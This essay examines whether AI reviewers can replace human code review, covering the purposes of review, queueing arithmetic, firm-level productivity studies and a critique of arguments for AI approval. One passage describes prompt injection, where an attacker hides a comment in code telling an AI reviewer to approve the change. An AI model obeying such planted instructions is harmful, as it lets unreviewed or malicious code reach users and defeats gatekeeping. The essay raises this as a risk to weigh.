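# Whether AI code review can remove the human review bottleneck

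## What code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it becomes part of the program. Many software companies and open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and offer changes to) do this, and some, including Google, require a colleague to approve almost every change.

Language models can now write code faster than people can check it, so finished changes wait for review. One proposed answer is to have language models do the checking too. How far that can work depends on how well the models find mistakes and how well they serve the other purposes of human review.

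### One change, from writing to release

An online shop might promise free delivery on orders of £50 or more but still charge for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The cause is a single line in the shop's program, which waives the charge when the total is greater than 50 instead of when it is 50 or more.

A developer copies the shared code to her own machine, corrects the comparison and adds an automatic test, a few lines of code that place an order of exactly £50 and report a failure if a delivery charge appears. She could also give the customer's complaint, in plain English, to a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat until a task is done. It would search for the line, edit it, run the tests and try again if they failed.

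Either way, the result is a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that the author submits for checking before anyone merges it. Meta and some other companies call it a diff. It shows the old lines alongside the new ones, with a note on what changed and why.

Submitting the change starts the automatic checks. A server runs the new test along with all the older ones, and other programs look for breaches of house style and known patterns of error. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Google, a failed check of this kind blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody wrote a test for an order with a discount voucher, the tests will miss a mistake there.

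Human review comes next. A person other than the author reads the change and comments on it or approves it. A reviewer of this change might ask whether the £50 is counted before or after a voucher is applied, or point out that the mobile app has its own copy of the same comparison. The author replies or edits the change, and they repeat the process if necessary. At Google, over 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments.

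Approval is the recorded decision that allows the author to merge the change. It is separate from the comments, so a reviewer can leave ten comments and still approve, or withhold approval without commenting. Google describes its own approval process as having three parts. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what the author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone the company has certified in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's conventions. Usually one person covers all three. Microsoft's practice is looser. Greiler notes in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that Microsoft's teams make their own rules and that some skip review for trivial changes.

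After approval, the author merges the change, which means adding it to the shared code. At the next deployment, the shop's servers start running the new version, and the fix reaches customers. A mistake that passes every check and reaches customers is called an escaped defect.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal procedure for code review in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Its sole purpose was to find defects. Each participant had a fixed role, and the process ran through planning, an overview, individual preparation, an inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. At the meeting, the code's author and the reviewers sat in one room and went through the code line by line. According to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, IBM had used the method for several years before Fagan published it, and inspectors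 worked from checklists of past trouble spots, looking for defects without trying to fix them.

The main weakness of traditional code inspection was that it required meetings. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time an inspection took. Open-source projects could not have used the method because their contributors might never meet. Until the late 2000s, most of the large ones reviewed changes by email. Dedicated review tools, including Google's Mondrian, Microsoft's CodeFlow and GitHub's pull requests, then made these exchanges more organized.

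The resulting practice is much lighter than an inspection. The reviewer works alone, when it suits her, and reads only the changed lines and the code around them. In the Google logs that Sadowski and colleagues analysed, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. Developers there spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

### Why developers do it

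Two company studies, both older than today's AI reviewers, examined why developers review code. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers and testers review real changes, interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by type, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues interviewed 12 employees, collected 44 survey responses about a recent change, and studied the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. Each study produced its own list of reasons. The two lists fit fairly well into four purposes, though some reasons fall outside them.

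| Purpose | Reasons given at Microsoft | Reasons given at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Finding defects | Accident prevention |
| Keeping standards | Code improvement | Maintaining norms |
| Spreading knowledge | Knowledge transfer, shared code ownership | Education |
| Keeping the team aware of changes | Team awareness and transparency | Tracking decisions |
| (No close match) | Alternative solutions | Gatekeeping |

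Finding defects came top at Microsoft, where 44% of the programmers, and the same share of the managers, named it as their first reason. Code improvement, which covers readability, consistency and the removal of dead code, ran close behind at 39% of programmers. (The published first choices sum to more than 100%, so some people presumably ranked two reasons level.)

An early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) lists style, proper tests and security oversight as benefits the company discovered later.

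Only 8% of Microsoft's programmers ranked spreading knowledge first among the purposes of review. Yet all but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning without being asked about it. Authors and reviewers learn from each other. In the delivery example, the author finds out about the mobile app, and the reviewer finds out how the checkout works. Google's logs are consistent with this. Developers in their first year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as others did, and developers had seen noticeably more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the rest. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that comments decrease because reviewers have fewer questions as authors get to know the code. That seems plausible, though reviewers may also be less critical of people they know.

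Code review keeps the team aware of what is changing, even when colleagues have no comments. Bacchelli and Bird watched one developer add his whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer for this reason. For managers, awareness also meant that nobody should be able to change the product in secret.

That is close to what Google's developers call gatekeeping, which means that no single developer can put arbitrary code into the product. Greiler observes that Microsoft's engineers did not describe review this way. Unlike the four purposes, gatekeeping cannot be achieved through comments alone, however good they are, because somebody has to be able to withhold approval. This difference matters a good deal once AI enters the process.

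### What reviewers find

Many developers name finding defects as their first reason for code review, but defects make up a small share of review comments. Of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted, 78 (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) concerned code improvement. Sixty-five of the 78 were about logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a forgotten edge case, so the delivery charge example is fairly typical. Six raised a high-level issue and five raised a security problem. One senior developer told them he had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss a security hole in the same change.

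*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gives similar figures, also from Microsoft. About 15% of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned long-term maintainability. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and gives little detail on how the comments were counted. At Google, 2 of the 44 survey respondents reported that the comments on their recent change had found a bug.

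Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage to reviewers' lack of understanding. To notice that the £50 should count after vouchers, a reviewer has to know how the shop treats vouchers, and she can't learn that from the changed line. Programmers in their survey rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of a change, and 91% agreed that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors judged only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time working on it.

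Still, the title of the 2015 paper overstates its results. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments about defects is not the share of defects that reviewers find. If a review drew four comments on average, and 15% of comments concerned defects and fell at random, about 48% of such reviews (1 − 0.85⁴) would turn up a possible defect. The post puts the figure at more than half. The objection is sound, although the average of four comments is a guess, and at Google most changes drew no comment beyond the approval.

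To know how well human review catches defects, we need its recall, the share of real defects that reviewers find. Researchers can't calculate recall from review comments alone, because missed defects leave no comments, so they need changes whose defects are already known. Review may also prevent defects without producing comments, because authors take more care over a change that a colleague will read, as Google remarks of its own engineers. Comment counts therefore don't measure how many defects human review stops. They do show that the defects reviewers write about are mostly small, and Bacchelli and Bird warned teams who relied on review to catch deep ones.

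### Three jobs for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is a language-model system that examines a code change, reports problems, and may also have the power to approve the change. People use the phrase "AI review" for at least three arrangements, and much of the disagreement about it comes from failing to distinguish them.

In the mildest arrangement, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer both comment on the pull request, and the human decides. Developers seem comfortable with this. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports research in which developers wanted AI to catch security problems and flag risky changes, but did not want it to merge code or carry final accountability.

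An AI reviewer can also screen changes before a human reviewer sees them. The author fixes the problems it reports, and a colleague then reviews the cleaner version and still approves every change. This extends an old idea. Google's developers already ran automatic analysers over their changes before sending them out, and Bacchelli and Bird recommended in 2013 that tools take over the low-level checks so that reviewers could look for subtler defects.

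Alternatively, the AI reviewer can approve a change in place of a human, so no colleague has to read it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for this in the great majority of cases, including bug fixes, dependency updates and incremental features. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. Meta already does something similar with its RADAR system. Houck describes how RADAR combines a language model's review with other automatic checks to handle selected changes of low to medium risk, and sends riskier ones to people.

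Only the last arrangement removes the wait for a human reviewer. Commenting and screening may shorten a colleague's review, but every change still has to wait in her queue.

Letting the AI approve changes is also the arrangement in which a missed problem does the most harm. If the AI reviewer overlooks the voucher problem when it is only commenting, the colleague reads the same lines and may notice. If it is screening, she may still notice, unless she skims the code because of a clean review (one that reports no problem). If it is approving, the mistake reaches customers unless a test covers it. The measure for false alarms is precision, the share of a reviewer's reported problems that are real. Low precision wastes people's time when the tool comments, and holds up sound changes when the tool has the power to approve.

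If an AI reviewer finds real defects that people had missed, that is a good reason to let it comment on code. Before letting it approve code, a company would also want to know what it misses that a colleague would have caught, which can't be learned from a list of the defects the AI found.

Automation also affects the other purposes of review unevenly. A colleague who reads each change learns the code and keeps up with what the team is doing. If she no longer reads them, she has to learn these things some other way. Monperrus thinks agents can serve all four purposes and proposes that they write explanations when a change merges, but he concedes that teams would need pair programming and mentoring to maintain the informal exchange between colleagues. Houck reports that Meta's engineers have said knowledge transfer could suffer as automated review expands. Gatekeeping changes the most. If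 a coding agent wrote the delivery fix and an AI reviewer approved it, the new line could be used to charge customers before any person had read it.

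## Whether human review is the step that holds software back

### How a review queue grows

How long a change waits for a reviewer depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are. A team that can review 20 changes a day and receives 16 has enough time overall, but five may arrive in one hour and none in the next, and some take much longer to read than others. Spare time in a quiet morning doesn't help with a busy afternoon, so a queue still forms.

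The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average delay. It treats the team as a single fast reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival, and it assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary widely (technically, both the gaps between arrivals and the review times follow exponential distributions). Call the number of changes that arrive each day λ, the number the team can review each day μ, and the average time from submission to the end of the review W. On average, a new change finds L others ahead of it. It has to wait for those L reviews and then for its own, and each takes 1/μ of a day, so W = (L + 1)/μ. But L also equals λW, because the number of changes in the system is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one stays. This is Little's law, which holds for almost any stable queue. Replacing L with λW and solving for W gives:

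W = 1/(μ − λ)

When 16 changes arrive for review each day, the delay W is 1/(20 − 16), or a quarter of a working day. When 19 arrive, it is 1/(20 − 19), or a full working day. Three more changes a day make the delay four times as long, even though reviewers work at the same speed.

The formula no longer applies once arrivals reach capacity, because the queue never settles at a steady length. At 24 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by 4 a day. After 20 working days, 80 changes are waiting, and the whole team would need four days to clear them even if no more came in.

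Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, points out that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it. That kept most queues in check without anyone planning it. His example of what happens now is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. (The maintainers may never have meant to review all of them, so the real queue could be shorter.)

In practice a backlog doesn't grow forever, because people spend more of the day reviewing, read less carefully, or skip the review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, on 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Any other changes between those periods would also affect the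 figures. Still, the rise in unreviewed merges is a reason not to judge a team by its queue alone, since a team can shorten the queue by checking less.

### How much time an AI reviewer would have to save

Suppose the team reviews 20 changes a day and each review takes 30 minutes of human time, for a total of 10 hours. An AI reviewer then starts commenting on every change first. It saves the human reviewer 10 minutes per change by catching simple problems, but she spends 4 minutes checking its comments because some are wrong. Each review now takes her 24 minutes, so the same 10 hours cover 25 changes, a 25% increase in capacity.

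If submissions stay where they were, the AI reviewer helps a lot. A team that receives 19 changes a day would see its average delay drop from a full working day to a sixth of one, or 80 minutes. But if coding agents double submissions from 16 to 32 a day, the backlog grows by 7 changes a day even with the AI reviewer. To get back to a delay of a quarter of a day, the team would need to review 36 changes a day, at under 17 minutes each. The AI reviewer would have to save more than 13 of every 30 minutes of review, after subtracting the time people spend on its comments.

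The team could also let the AI reviewer approve some changes alone. At 24 minutes per review, people could handle 21 of the 32 changes with a quarter-day delay, so the AI reviewer would have to take the other 11. It would probably have to take more, because a company would give it the simple changes, and the ones left for people would take longer than average to review.

An AI reviewer can also lengthen the review queue. If its precision is low, and it saves 4 minutes per review but adds 6, each review takes 32 minutes and capacity falls to 18.75 changes a day. A team that was just keeping up with 19 changes a day would start to fall behind.

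### Code and finished work at 718 firms

The arithmetic shows how review could hold a team back. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) has some of the best data on whether it does so at real companies. The data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, and cover about 300 million events, such as code submissions, completed tasks and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. The figures below are from the 4 August 2026 version, which covers roughly 700,000 workers at 718 firms. A German podcast episode from November, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives 720,542 developers at 655 firms, presumably from a later version. The estimates may have changed with fewer firms in the sample.

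Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change in output at a firm after it adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. If pull requests rose by 15% at the adopter and by 5% at the other firms, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the firms would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That seems reasonable, though a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be getting faster at other things.

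They separated coding assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat window, from coding agents.

| Measure | Effect of adopting assistants | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved steps in the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished work | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

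Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and whole features that teams had marked as resolved in planning tools such as Jira, which teams do once the code is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. A smaller rise is possible, but finished work grew by less than the amount of code did. Bigger tasks could have hidden a real gain, so Chen and Stratton also trained a model to predict how long each task should take. They found no sign that tasks had become bigger.

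Their explanation is a bottleneck at code review. Press accounts disagree about one of the figures behind it. The summary of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives 49% as the rise in comments per pull request, but the text gives it as the rise in the time to review and merge. The text is right. It has that time rising from 7.03 days to 10.48, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports the same, with comments up 35%. These times are averages, probably pulled up by a few changes that stay open for weeks, and they include the time authors spend responding to comments.

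UA.News also reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. In a busy queue, the repeat reviews can matter more than the extra submissions. If the team that receives 16 changes a day sends back one in ten after each review, it has to do about 17.8 reviews a day (16 ÷ 0.9). If it sends back one in five, it has to do 20, which is the most it can manage, and the queue never settles at a stable length.

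However, a longer review does not by itself reduce the amount of finished work. If changes take 10.48 days to merge instead of 7.03, each one is finished about three and a half days later, but after the first few weeks just as many are finished each month. By Little's law, the number of open pull requests rises by about 83% (1.23 times the arrival rate × 1.49 times the time to merge), and it can stay at that level. Review can keep output flat over many months only if the backlog keeps growing, authors abandon changes, or developers give up other work to review. Some evidence suggests that developers gave up other work, since the share of employees who review code rose by 14% while Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment.

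The larger difficulty is that their design measures the effect of adopting agents, not the effect of also speeding up review, since no firm in the study was randomly assigned extra reviewers. Something other than slow review could be keeping finished work flat. Jellyfish, in a post about a preliminary version of the study with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, suggests that developers may spend the time they save on testing and old problems in the code, that companies may be using AI on low-priority work, or that it may be too early to see results. The post also says pull requests are moving through faster, while the August version found the opposite for agents.

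The results also don't show what AI review can do about the problem, because people were still doing most of the reviewing. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI tool for code review, but according to UA.News those tools wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

### From lines of code to releases

In the May 2026 version of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among individual developers. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They looked at autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

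Developers who aren't recorded as using AI today may well be using it privately, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They checked that the two groups followed the same trend beforehand, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to see whether it produced false effects. A developer may still adopt a tool because she is about to start a big project, but for autocomplete they could compare their estimate with earlier field experiments.

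The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what the developers would otherwise have produced.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code and put out releases, the packaged versions of software that people use, 30% more often. Infobae's *Por qué la IA acelera tu trabajo pero no tu empresa* (2026) gives a larger sample of over 500,000 developers and a 240% rise in weekly code changes, presumably from a later version of the study, but the rise in releases is still 30%.

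Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a weak-link model. At each stage, output from the stage before combines with human effort, and people can replace only a little of one with more of the other. The number that describes this is the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, where extra frames are useless without extra wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. With that value, and with equal weights chosen here only for illustration, the output of a stage is:

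Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even unlimited growth in X raises it by only 26%. After that doubling, more code from the agents would make almost no difference until people at the next stage could do more.

But H includes everything people do at the later stages, such as deciding what belongs in a release and preparing it, as well as code review. Demirer and colleagues also derived the 0.25 from the same shrinking effects it is supposed to explain, so it describes the gap under their model but can't confirm that the model is right.

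Much of the gap appears before review begins, with the multiple falling from 17.3 for lines of code to 2.5 for pull requests. Part of this drop may occur because pull requests hold more code than they used to, which gives reviewers more to read in each one. The multiple then falls to 1.3 for releases, and only this second drop could come from a wait for review. Even there, counting releases misses growth in their size. If a project releases once a month and puts twice as many improvements into each release, the count doesn't change.

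Some of what holds software back is also outside the development team's control. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Faster review wouldn't increase that use. Their data don't cover software that companies build for internal use or for other companies, where review is often stricter.

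### Changes that wait after review

In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, quoted in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, 85% believed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab's report also lists compliance, security scanning and deployment as places where work gets stuck, so "validating" may cover much more than a colleague reading a pull request.

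Octopus Deploy thinks the 85% are wrong. It says that 92% of teams deploy changes in batches rather than one at a time. If approved changes are already waiting to be deployed, faster review only adds to the number waiting. On this view, the constraint is whatever makes these teams deploy in batches, such as manual testing or an approval board that meets once a week. The argument draws on Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, which holds that saving time at any step except the slowest doesn't speed up the whole process. Octopus Deploy sells deployment software, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, just as sellers of AI reviewers have an interest in human review being the bottleneck.

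The objection is a good one, but a pile of changes waiting after review proves less than Octopus Deploy claims. Suppose the team that merges 16 changes a day releases them all every Friday. A change spends a quarter of a day in review and then waits an average of two and a half days for release. If review became instant, 19 out of 20 changes would still reach users on the same Friday, and the twentieth would go out five working days earlier. The average time from submission to release would drop from 2.75 days to 2.5, a small gain. If review instead took 10.48 days, the average in Chen and Stratton's study, it would be much longer than the wait for release, even though the team still released in batches.

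The Friday release also doesn't limit how many changes the team can release. If the team merges 32 changes a day, it can release 160 on Friday where it used to release 80, as long as it can test them all. The release becomes the limiting step only if the backlog of approved changes keeps growing from one Friday to the next.

Figures from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, suggest that many changes get stuck earlier than Octopus Deploy supposes. O'Reilly reports that across 28 million CircleCI runs, total activity rose by 59%, while the median team's throughput on the main branch (the shared code) fell by 7%. If changes were getting through review and piling up before deployment, throughput on the main branch should have risen. The delay before the merge could come from review, but also from failing tests or work that developers never submit. O'Reilly also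 quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as what slows her team down.

### How one organisation could find out

A company can test whether human review is holding back its software by recording when each change is submitted, first gets a response from a reviewer, is approved, is merged, and becomes available to users. For each step, it can then count how many changes enter and leave each week and how many are waiting. A steady backlog indicates a delay, while a backlog that grows week after week as the number of changes leaving stays level indicates that the step has reached its capacity. Octopus Deploy recommends counting the changes that have passed review but aren't yet live for users. The company also needs to count the changes still waiting for review, and to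 track both counts over time.

The company should also separate the time a change waits for a reviewer from the time it waits for its author, because faster reviewers can shorten only the first. Even that wait may be caused by something other than a shortage of reviewing time. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from LinearB, another analytics vendor, on 2.7 million pull requests. Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. One reason the article gives is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through. Naming an owner for each of these changes might shorten the wait without an AI reviewer.

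Even good records leave some doubt, because teams with slow reviews may differ from other teams in other ways too, so an experiment would give a clearer answer. The company could pick half its teams at random, give them extra reviewing time for two or three months, and compare how many finished tasks each half releases to users. The extra time should come from people outside those teams, since otherwise the teams would have fewer hours for writing and testing. If reviews get faster but the teams don't release more finished work, review wasn't holding them back, and an AI reviewer that only speeds up review won't help them release more.

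The result could differ between teams and change over time. In *TBM 427*, John Cutler (cutlefish) doubts that product development usually has a single bottleneck, because its constraints affect each other and keep shifting. A team that comfortably reviews its 16 changes a day may have 24 to review after adopting coding agents, so a company that ran the experiment before then would have to run it again.

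## The argument that AI reviewers can clear the queue

A team that is short of reviewing time can find more reviewers, submit fewer changes, or let software approve some of them. Monperrus makes a forceful case for the last option in *The End of Code Review*. His argument has three premises:

1. Coding agents can serve every purpose of code review, faster and more cheaply than people can.
2. When an agent has written the code, compulsory human review gives no real assurance, and it can't keep up with the volume.
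3. The cost of compulsory human review now exceeds its benefit, at least for routine changes.

He concludes that an independent agent should review what a coding agent writes, with people stepping in only when the agents are unsure or a change exceeds a set level of risk. He would also leave to people new architecture, regulated code and any change whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen, which may be the largest exception.

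Monperrus says he ran no new study, so his argument depends on how well his reasoning and the work he cites support each premise.

### Fixing a reported bug and finding an unknown one

His main evidence that agents are capable enough is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best score has risen from under 2% to more than 80%.

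But an agent that starts from a bug report already knows that something is wrong, while a reviewer gets a change that may have no bugs. In the free delivery example, the SWE-bench version of the job begins with a customer's complaint about an order of exactly £50. The original code's reviewer would have had to think of trying £50 unprompted. An agent could therefore be excellent at fixing reported bugs and mediocre at review. According to *What Three June 2026 Papers Mean for Codex CLI Review Workflows* (2026), review agents together handle only about 40% of the real review tasks in c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore.

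For review itself, Monperrus relies partly on *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). He describes the model's comments as at least comparable to those of trained human reviewers in a significant fraction of cases. The model was tiny by today's standards. One of its tasks was to predict whether a change needed a comment, and it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, Li and colleagues labelled a change as correct if no human reviewer had commented on it. If the model noticed a defect that the reviewer had missed, the test counted this as an error, so it can't show that a model finds what people miss. Six programmers also rated the model's written comments, but the gain that Li and colleagues emphasise, about 20%, is over other models rather than over human reviewers.

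Monperrus also cites *Automated Code Review in Practice*, which he dates to 2023. He may mean *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), which describes a company where developers acted on 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. That is a good sign that the comments were useful, but the figure doesn't count defects the tool missed. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it halved in one project.

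These systems are old, and better evidence now exists, much of it from companies that sell AI reviewers. The first premise could be right about defects even though the citations for it are weak.

Monperrus accepts that a language model may silently approve a change where an unsure colleague would speak up. He would have several agents review each change, using different models and prompts, and train them to flag uncertainty. He also accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security hole it tends to write, and would leave security approval to specialised models. Both remedies work only to the extent that the reviewers miss different things from each other and from the code's author.

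### Style, knowledge and gatekeeping

Monperrus is on firmer ground with style, since programs already enforce formatting and language models can extend this to naming and documentation.

For knowledge transfer, he expects the explanations that agents would write at each merge to be richer than a busy colleague's comments. They may well be, but nobody would have to read them, whereas a colleague who has to approve a change has a reason to read it. Ronacher describes another loss in *The Tower Keeps Rising*, an essay that the developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. A developer who wanted to change somebody else's storage code used to have to read it and ask its owner questions. Ronacher thinks much of the delay this caused was waste, but that some of it helped the two people find out whether they still agreed on how the system worked.

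Monperrus takes his list of purposes from the Microsoft study, so the list leaves out the gatekeeping that Google's developers valued. An AI reviewer can also withhold approval, but Monperrus acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in the code, for example in a comment, telling the AI to approve the change. This is a form of prompt injection, and he acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against it. A human colleague who read the same comment would probably report it. While AI reviewers remain vulnerable in this way, Monperrus's claim about "every purpose" is too strong.

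### What weak human review proves

Monperrus argues that an agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code containing subtle errors, and that people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. He may be correct, but his source is a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents by years. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that on GitHub, agents' pull requests drew fewer reviews and less discussion than people's and merged several times faster. Reviewers may be approving them with little scrutiny, or agents may be getting simpler tasks. The trends are also unstable, and in LinearB's data agents' pull requests waited much longer for a review.

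Even if human review is as weak as Monperrus says, AI review may not be good enough to replace it. Suppose people catch 20% of the defects in agents' code. Replacing them with an AI reviewer would be an improvement if it caught 50%, but would make things worse if it caught 10%. The second premise covers only how many defects people catch, while the conclusion also depends on how many the AI reviewer catches.

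The premise also fits badly with his exceptions. If human review gives no assurance, it is odd to keep it for the riskiest changes. The best reply is probably that people review badly because they have too much to review, and would do better with a tenth as many changes. That is plausible, but it supports only the weaker claim that human reviewers are overloaded.

Monperrus's case is stronger on volume. In a separate essay on unequal speed, he notes that a competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines a day, which a colleague can keep up with, while a language model writes that much in seconds. He predicts that reviewers facing this will burn out, cut corners and end up approving everything. He makes the same argument about scientific papers, since a model can draft fifty in the time a careful reader takes to read one. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker",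 and he thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI to do both the writing and the checking.

The rule is too broad, because no company has to submit for review everything its agents can write. If agents can produce 40 changes a day and the team has time to review 20, it can pick the 20 most valuable. It can also require developers to check an agent's work before asking a colleague to, as Willison recommends. Some of what the agents could write goes unused, but the team may still release more than it did before it had agents.

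### What a human review is worth

For the third premise, Monperrus says that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and cites the Google study. But Sadowski and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 hours a week, which is only 8% of a 40-hour week, and their median was lower. He also cites them when he says that developers dislike reviewing. All 44 people in their survey agreed that code review at Google was valuable, though people can value work they dislike. These slips don't defeat the argument, since agents have added a lot of code to review since 2018.

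The larger problem is that the value of a review depends on the change. Suppose an AI reviewer has already passed it. Let p be the chance that it still contains a serious defect, r the chance that a human reviewer would catch that defect, D the harm the defect would do and C the cost of the human review, including the delay. Counting only the defects it prevents, the review is worth doing when:

p × r × D > C

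Suppose a review costs £30, one change in 100 still has a serious defect, and a colleague would catch 30% of these. The review pays for itself if the defect would cost more than £10,000 (30 ÷ 0.003). A mistake in how the shop stores card details could cost far more than that, while a mistake in the delivery charge might cost less if customers complained quickly.

Monperrus argues that p × r shrinks as agents improve while C stays the same, and that review is already no longer worthwhile for "the vast majority" of changes. He seems right about the trend, but he doesn't estimate p, r or D for any kind of change, so he has no basis for the second claim. The Claude Code team's Osmani, Lunt and Wang put the question better by asking what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it.

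AI review also has drawbacks. Monperrus calls it instantaneous and deterministic, so the same change would always get the same review. But Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes the company's agents as non-deterministic in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton also expects spending on automated review to grow with the volume of code.

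### One counterexample is enough to reject a change

A more general reason to think AI reviewers could keep up with coding agents is that checking an answer often takes less work than producing it. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to reach the first factor, 83, while confirming that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Code can work in a similar way. To write a correct change, an agent may have to read much of a program and try several designs. To reject a wrong one, a reviewer needs only one counterexample, such as an order of exactly £50 that still incurs a delivery charge. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and gave a newer reviewer varying amounts of computation to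 find them again. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation that the coding agent had spent writing the code. When they reduced the reviewer's computation, the share of problems it found fell faster on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than on code written by people. The test included only known problems, so it doesn't measure how many go unnoticed.

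A counterexample can only justify rejecting a change, though. To approve one, the reviewer has to be confident that no counterexample exists. If order totals can range from £0 to £1,000, the delivery rule has 100,001 possible totals, and ten kinds of voucher (or none) bring that to about 1.1 million cases. A computer could try all of those, but the result may also depend on the date, the customer's address and what other programs are doing. When a search finds nothing, either the change is correct or the reviewer looked in the wrong places. The queue clears only when reviewers approve changes, so easy rejection helps less than it first seems to.

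Checking a change takes the least effort when somebody has written down what it should do and mistakes show up as soon as the reviewer runs the code. For example, a reviewer can check a faster version of an existing function by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Checking takes much more effort when a fault appears only under heavy traffic or after months of use.

### When nobody wrote down what the change should do

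Suppose a customer orders £55 of goods with a £10 voucher, and the new code charges for delivery. An AI reviewer can run this order in a second. But unless somebody recorded whether the £50 minimum for free delivery applies before or after vouchers, it can't tell whether the charge is a mistake, and the check takes as long as finding a person who knows.

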